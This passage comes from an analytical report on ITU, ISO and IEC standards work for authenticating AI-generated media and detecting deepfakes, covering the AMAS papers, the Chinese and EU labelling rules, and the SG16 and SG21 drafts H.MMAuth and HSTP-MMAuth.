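The map is an uneven guide. It includes a 2012 review of watermarking for medical images, which is not a standard. Eight of the descriptions end with the same sentence about content being easy to identify and retrieve, even the one for a draft method of testing how well watermarks survive. The map is therefore little help to a reader choosing between two specifications.

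A more serious shortcoming is that the map does not identify which standards are missing. AMAS had promised to identify gaps, and Sala presented the paper as revealing them. The paper's conclusion refers to "existing gaps" but does not list them. It recommends harmonizing overlapping standards, developing frameworks that work together, exploring new watermarks for synthetic media, and promoting adoption through education and pilot projects. Anyone turning these recommendations into a work item would first have to do the analysis that AMAS had set out to do.

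### Advice for governments

The policy paper is more practical. According to ITU, it followed a study of regulation, policy and practice in 60 countries. Buttle and Parokkil organize their advice around prevention, detection and response. Prevention includes labels, watermarks, provenance records and public education.

They recommend that policymakers take part in standards work, use international standards when testing new rules on a small scale, and respect privacy. They also recommend that governments support *conformity assessment* (checking that a product meets a standard) and consider a certification scheme for tools that authenticate media. They advise technology companies to follow international standards, appoint someone to keep track of them, and consider digital signatures, secure timestamps and hashes that reveal tampering.

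Certification is the best of these ideas, but certified C2PA validators disagree with each other, which shows that certification should require passing demanding tests. Buttle and Parokkil say a scheme should include testing, but they leave the tests to others.

Their checklists are less convincing. One is a colour-coded matrix from which a regulator can choose a combination of standards, guidance and regulations. According to the instructions, the more of these a scheme includes, "the higher the level of assurance". But adding standards does not necessarily raise assurance, because two standards may cover the same weakness or leave the same gap. Assurance depends on which methods a regulator combines and what they show, as the analysis by Young and colleagues made clear.

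The references also contain mistakes. The policy paper gives JPEG Trust a different ISO number from the one in the technical paper, published the same day. The Japanese Standards Association's translators added a note correcting the number of another standard. A regulator who copied either mistake into a rule would point companies to the wrong document.

Both papers carry a disclaimer that they did not go through formal approval and do not necessarily represent the official positions of ITU, ISO or IEC. Le Poidevin, probably referring to these papers, nevertheless reported from the summit that ITU "urged" companies to use advanced detection tools. Readers could easily mistake a forum's advice for a decision by a UN agency.

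### What happened to deepfake detection

By July 2025 the collaboration had dropped deepfake detection from its name, and the technical map had no separate group for detection.

Detection had not disappeared entirely. H.VADS, an ITU draft on how to assess services that detect fake video, appears on the map under "trust and authenticity", and the description of JPEG Trust also mentions detection. But watermarking and declarations of rights each have their own group, although declarations of rights have little to do with whether a picture is real.

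Detection plays a larger part in the policy paper, where it is the second of the three stages. According to the paper's table, which ITU reproduces, detection tools create a "back and forth war" with people who try to evade them. Buttle and Parokkil also describe the neural networks that detectors use and mention OpenMFC, a programme of the US standards agency NIST that sets benchmarks for media forensics. But they conclude that the three key areas are watermarking, content provenance and authenticity.

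Detectors become obsolete quickly, which is a good reason for this emphasis, and the backgrounds of the people who led the mapping may also have contributed to it. But detectors still need shared tests and rules for reporting false alarms, and one draft on video does not cover pictures or cloned voices.

AMAS said it would give further updates at the International AI Standards Summit, which ITU, ISO and IEC scheduled for 2 and 3 December 2025 in Seoul. By July 2026 it had released an updated technical paper and a new policy paper on the laws that different regions are adopting for generative AI. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala announced both papers and a programme for student researchers, and called for laws on deepfakes to include media literacy. Sala also described a shift from identifying the problem towards "dynamically tracking evolving standards and policy directives",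 which is useful but means that AMAS was following the lawmakers it had hoped to guide.

### Lawmakers did not wait

China's regulators issued their Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, four months before AMAS published its first papers. The rules took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory Chinese national standard, GB 45438-2025, and neither relies on an ITU Recommendation. The rules require labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the content as synthetic and give its provider and a reference number. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms have to check for the hidden labels and tell users what they find.

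The European Union's AI Act also contains transparency duties, and the EU has a voluntary code to help companies meet them. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drafted the Code, which has separate rules for companies that provide AI systems and for those that use them (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Most of the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the law firm Philip Lee gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for machine-readable marking.

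Under the Code, providers sign and timestamp metadata that records whether AI generated or altered the content, and add an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional. The Code's metadata section does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria. If IPTC is right, the EU's metadata rules in practice rely on an industry specification that predates AMAS. The July 2025 policy paper also recommended signatures and timestamps, but C2PA already used both, so the similarity is weak evidence that AMAS influenced the Code.

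The Code treats detection much as AMAS does. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), providers promise to offer a tool that lets people check whether content is AI-generated. Forensic detection is optional. Providers also promise that their solutions will work across different systems, which they can hardly achieve without common formats, at least for watermarks.

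A company that offers the same image generator in Europe and China must now follow two sets of rules. It can comply with both by putting both kinds of metadata in one file, but a program built to read Content Credentials may ignore a Chinese label. This is a small version of the patchwork that Badiei warned about. AMAS is well placed to work on translating between the two formats, because Adobe and CAICT each have a vice-chair there.

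## What Study Group 16 and its successor did with the work

AMAS does not write standards, so a study group would have to draft any Recommendations that followed from the May 2024 calls. The multimedia group, SG16, was the obvious candidate.

### What SG16 had to offer

SG16's mandate included multimedia applications, terminals, protocols, signal processing and media coding, according to a report on its work from January to July (ITU, 2024). Media coding was its greatest asset, because the people who define a video format are well placed to reserve space in it for a signature. A coding standard specifies how a device turns pictures or sound into data and back, and SG16 developed several such standards with ISO and IEC. It shared the text of JPEG 2000 with the JPEG committee. Through the Joint Video Experts Team (JVET), it maintained H.264 and H.265, which phones, cameras and streaming services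 use.

SG16 had also started early. *Proposal for a new work item on authentication technologies for multimedia content* (2024), from Eisert's employer, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Fraunhofer HHI), is dated 1 April 2024. SG16 took up the idea at its meeting in Rennes later that month and named the draft H.MMAuth. According to ITU, it could be "instrumental in combating fake news and media". Onoe therefore had grounds for telling AI Governance Day on 29 May that ITU was already working on such standards. SG16 had agreed to H.MMAuth about five weeks before the summit began, although ITU's database lists it as registered on 10 June 2024, which can make it look like a response to the summit.

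### A group about to be merged

Watermarking fit less naturally in SG16 because the security group, SG17, already had a draft on the subject, X.ig-dw. SG17's experts proposed the draft in February 2024, SG17 informed SG16 in March, and SG16 replied in May.

The draft advises organizations on setting objectives, choosing a watermarking algorithm and offering watermarking as a service, according to ITU's *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking*. Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile support the draft. The main uses are tracing leaked data and protecting the integrity of live video and other widely distributed content. AI-generated content is only one of many types of material it covers, along with documents, web pages and databases. The description includes nothing that would let one company's detector read another company's watermark, which was the problem Bogdan-Martin raised on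 31 May.

X.ig-dw has since become X.2210. SG17 "determined" it in December 2025, which opens the formal consultation of governments. ITU planned to finish it in the third quarter of 2026. SG17 was still revising the text when it posted three versions of the *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210 (ex X.ig-dw)* (2026) between 31 May and 5 June.

SG16 never met in full after the summit. At its last full meeting, in Rennes, members learned of the planned merger with SG9, and the leaders of both groups had to draft a joint mandate. SG16's working parties, which divide up the group's Questions, met once more, for a single day. ITU-T's governing assembly completed the merger later that year.

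That meeting, on 30 August 2024, created the 14 work items listed in ITU's *Joint WP1/16, 2/16 and 3/16 results (30 August 2024)* (2024). Four are about vehicles, three about health, three about video surveillance and industrial cameras, two about museums and cultural heritage, and two about immersive live events. None of the titles is about watermarking or deepfakes.

This is weak evidence that SG16 ignored the call, because the expert groups on AI and on multimedia frameworks, where a draft on deepfakes was most likely to appear, received no proposals for new work items of any kind at their August meetings. Only three months had passed since the call, and some members may have been waiting for AMAS to identify the gaps in standards.

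SG16 had assigned H.MMAuth to its experts on multimedia frameworks, but it was not among the ten drafts they worked on that August. Their online meeting had 20 participants, while about 375 people had attended JVET's meeting in Sapporo in July. SG16's strength in video coding was of little use to H.MMAuth because the coding experts were working on other things.

### A detection standard older than the call

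In 2024, ITU published Recommendation F.748.32, *Requirements and architecture of AI-based detection technologies for multimedia messages*. The standard was approved on 29 October, five months after Bogdan-Martin asked for standards on deepfake detection. Its supporters include Huawei and CAICT.

SG16 began the work in May 2021, so it was not a response to the 2024 summit. The group had planned to give its consent at Rennes but postponed this until August.

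F.748.32 may have little to do with deepfakes. ITU's summary lists requirements, an architecture, a detection strategy and a detection procedure, but not what the AI should detect. Until August 2022 the title also contained "5G", which suggests a system for screening messages on mobile networks, perhaps for fraud or banned content. AMAS left F.748.32 off its map of authenticity standards in July 2025, although the Recommendation was already in force.

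### How H.MMAuth works

H.MMAuth is meant for publishers such as governments, companies and news organizations. ITU's *Framework for authentication of multimedia content* (2024), the draft's entry in the work programme, outlines the method. For a broadcaster's video, it would work like this:

1. The broadcaster's encoder takes a specified range of bytes in the video stream and computes their hash.
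2. The encoder signs the hash with the broadcaster's private key and sends the signature to the viewer.
3. The viewer's decoder obtains the broadcaster's public key through a certificate that follows X.509, an older ITU Recommendation that web browsers also use to check the identity of websites.
4. The decoder computes the hash of the bytes it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches.

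The signature for a range of bytes *m* sent by the broadcaster is *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. The decoder accepts the bytes *m′* that the viewer receives only if Verify(public key, H(*m′*), *s*) succeeds. With a good hash function, this happens in practice only when *m′* and *m* are identical.

The decoder must not take the public key from the video. Otherwise a forger could sign a fake with a new private key, attach the matching public key and pass the check. A certificate prevents this because a trusted organization has vouched that the key belongs to the broadcaster. The method depends on that organization carefully checking who gets a certificate in the broadcaster's name.

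The signature protects only the data within its byte range, so a range that covered the pictures but not the sound would let a forger replace the politician's words.

### What the signature proves about a clip

Suppose a broadcaster signs a clip in which a politician denies taking a bribe. Someone changes the words to turn the denial into a confession but leaves the signature in place. A video platform recompresses the original clip to save bandwidth. Someone else generates an unsigned video of the politician confessing.

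| What the viewer receives | Result | What the result proves |
|---|---|---|
| The original clip | Pass | The holder of the broadcaster's key signed exactly these bytes |
| The altered clip | Fail | These are not the bytes that the broadcaster signed |
| The recompressed clip | Fail | These are not the bytes that the broadcaster signed |
| The unsigned fake | Nothing to check | Nothing, since most genuine videos are unsigned too |

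The altered and recompressed clips get the same result, although one is a forgery and the other shows what the broadcaster filmed. Recompression changes the data even when viewers see no difference, and a hash cannot distinguish a harmless change from a malicious one. A clip that passes can still mislead, because the politician may be lying or someone may have fooled the broadcaster with a fake before it signed the clip.

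The result of a signature check therefore depends on who does it and when. Suppose forgers alter 10 of 1,000 signed clips without removing the signatures, and a platform then recompresses all 1,000. If viewers' devices check the clips, all 1,000 fail, although only 10 of them were forged. If the platform checks the clips before recompressing them, only the 10 altered ones fail.

The platform could then sign its own versions of the other 990, but viewers would have to trust that it had done the check and changed nothing important. A sensible forger would also remove the broadcaster's signature, so that the altered clip looked like any other unsigned video.

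H.MMAuth would be most useful where the signed bytes reach the viewer unchanged, such as in a broadcaster's own app. It could also help an editor who receives the original file from an agency. It would help much less with videos that people copy from one social network to another, which is how many deepfakes spread.

Content Credentials also bind a signature to a hash, so they have the same problem, but they add a record of edits and any use of AI. ITU's description of H.MMAuth covers only who signed the content and whether it has changed. That makes H.MMAuth simpler, but it leaves much of Onoe's request for provenance standards to others.

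### SG21 takes over

The merged group, SG21, held its first meeting in January 2025. By the last day, an associate rapporteur had proposed adding authenticity to the remit of Question 6, in *Multimedia Authenticity content to update terms of reference of Q6/21* (2025). This made sense because Question 6 covers visual, audio and signal coding and oversees the group's part in JVET.

SG21 also has a working party called "Media authenticity, processing and AI-enabled applications", which contains Questions 5, 6 and 7. The name is a sign of progress, because SG16's list of lead roles had not mentioned authenticity.

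H.MMAuth went to Question 9, which belongs to the working party on infrastructure and the metaverse. The coding experts in Question 6 began a separate Technical Paper with a confusingly similar name, HSTP-MMAuth. The watermarking guidelines stayed in SG17. Anyone who wanted ITU to consider signatures, provenance records and watermarks together would have had to follow three sets of experts in two study groups.

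### The Technical Paper of July 2026

At its meeting of 6 to 17 July 2026, SG21 agreed on HSTP-MMAuth, a paper that describes how to organize authentication from the camera to the viewer (ITU, 2026). Dolby and Fraunhofer HHI supported the paper, and ITU planned to liaise on it with C2PA and the JPEG and MPEG groups. The details below come from the spring 2026 draft, *Multimedia authentication framework, workflows and procedures*, by the paper's editor, Sodagar (2026).

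Sodagar defines media authentication as showing that media is "true, genuine, or valid according to its producer", which does not establish that the producer told the truth. The draft covers only authentication through metadata attached to the content, so it does not help detect unsigned deepfakes.

In the streaming workflow, a camera supplies information about a video's origin, and editing software adds to it. When the contributor packages the video, a function called the "authentication author" computes hashes, signs them and embeds the results. A broadcaster can check the video on arrival, edit it and add new authentication data. The viewer's player checks the video in short stretches, called verification periods, as it plays. This suits live television, where nobody can sign the whole programme in advance. If the data for a stretch arrives late, the player may label that stretch "not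 yet verified" rather than treat it as a failure.

The broadcaster may also remove or redact metadata, preferably in a way that leaves the rest verifiable. This could protect someone who filmed police violence, as Gregory wanted, but in this workflow the broadcaster decides, not the person who filmed.

A streaming service or the viewer's own device may insert advertisements after the broadcaster has signed the programme, which can break the authentication check. Sodagar wants the programme to remain verifiable and lets each advertisement carry its own authentication data. If an insertion breaks the check, the service can create new data for the combined video or remove the signal that tells the player to expect authentication. Removing the signal avoids a false alarm, but it also makes the video look as if nobody ever signed it, which is what an attacker would want.

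The file-based workflow is similar, except that the authentication data may be stored in the file, in a separate file or in an online service. Sodagar notes that people may check an archived file long after someone made it, which requires reliable timestamps and information about old certificates. C2PA has already run into this problem with the Arizona image, which stopped passing validation within a year.

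Cross-authentication checks that media belong together. A forger could combine a genuine video of a politician with false subtitles or with a genuine recording from a different speech. The video and the recording would each pass a separate check. To prevent this, the packager also authenticates the combination. A streaming manifest, which lists the media available to a player, can also specify which tracks belong together.

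The broadcast workflow largely copies the streaming one. It assumes that nobody changes the programme during transmission and that the receiver can go online to get certificates. A television connected only to an aerial therefore could not do the check.

Sodagar's general approach to recompression is to have whoever changes the video create new authentication data. This is right in principle, but it works only if every company that handles the video takes part, and the audits of platforms' labels give little reason to expect that.

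The draft also leaves the hardest choices open. It does not define a cryptographic algorithm, a certificate authority policy, a container format, a manifest syntax or a rights management system, though other standards may supply these. Two companies could follow the draft and still be unable to check each other's videos, and it does not settle who may receive a certificate in a newspaper's name. It is a useful plan for engineers, but a manufacturer could not build it into a television and test for compliance.

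At the same meeting, SG21 also agreed on a Technical Report, *Methodologies for mitigating misinformation and disinformation with Artificial Intelligence* (FSTR.MIS-AI), which treats AI as part of the remedy. Its subject is broader than deepfakes and could include the false text and fake accounts that worried Chowdhury. Like the Technical Paper, it sets no requirements.

### Where the drafts stood in December 2026

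H.MMAuth gained some support in June 2026, when the Turkish companies Saattek and Türk Telekom submitted a *Proposal to update H.MMAuth* (2026). SG21 revised the draft in July, but in September ITU still listed it as "under study", with medium priority and a target date of 2026. Fraunhofer HHI was still the only supporting member named in the entry.

H.MMAuth is probably late because too few members have made it a priority. Slow procedure does not fully explain the delay, since the group can evidently finish a demanding technical standard in a little over two years when enough members want it. At Rennes in April 2024, where H.MMAuth began, SG16 also called for proposals for a standard on coding biomedical signals, and SG21 consented to that standard, T.261, in July 2026. Jonathan Pfaff and Heiko Schwarz, who edit H.MMAuth, are also among the editors of follow-up work on T.261.

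The rest of SG21's July meeting supports this explanation. Judging by their titles, none of the 46 draft Recommendations and amendments that received consent deals with signing media, watermarking or deepfakes. SG21 also helped organize events on accessibility, robots and other "embodied" AI, and connected cars at the AI for Good summit, which took place in Geneva during the same fortnight.

SG21 also started 63 new work items in July. The working party named for media authenticity took on 22 of them, including drafts on power lines, petrochemical plants and forest fires. The closest to the 2024 call is F.AI-TMD, a Brazilian proposal for requirements on trustworthy multimedia in digital public infrastructure. The "DF" in F.DF-RefFram, another new item in Question 9, stands for "data fabric", a way of managing data, not "deepfake".

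H.MMAuth could next receive consent on 17 December 2026, when the working party responsible for it meets in Geneva. It is not among the six drafts ITU lists for consent at that meeting, but the list also allows for other drafts that mature in time, so the experts could still add it. Even then, the four-week Last Call would push approval into 2027. The working party on media authenticity plans to meet in Brisbane in January, and all of SG21 will meet in Geneva from 19 to 30 April 2027.
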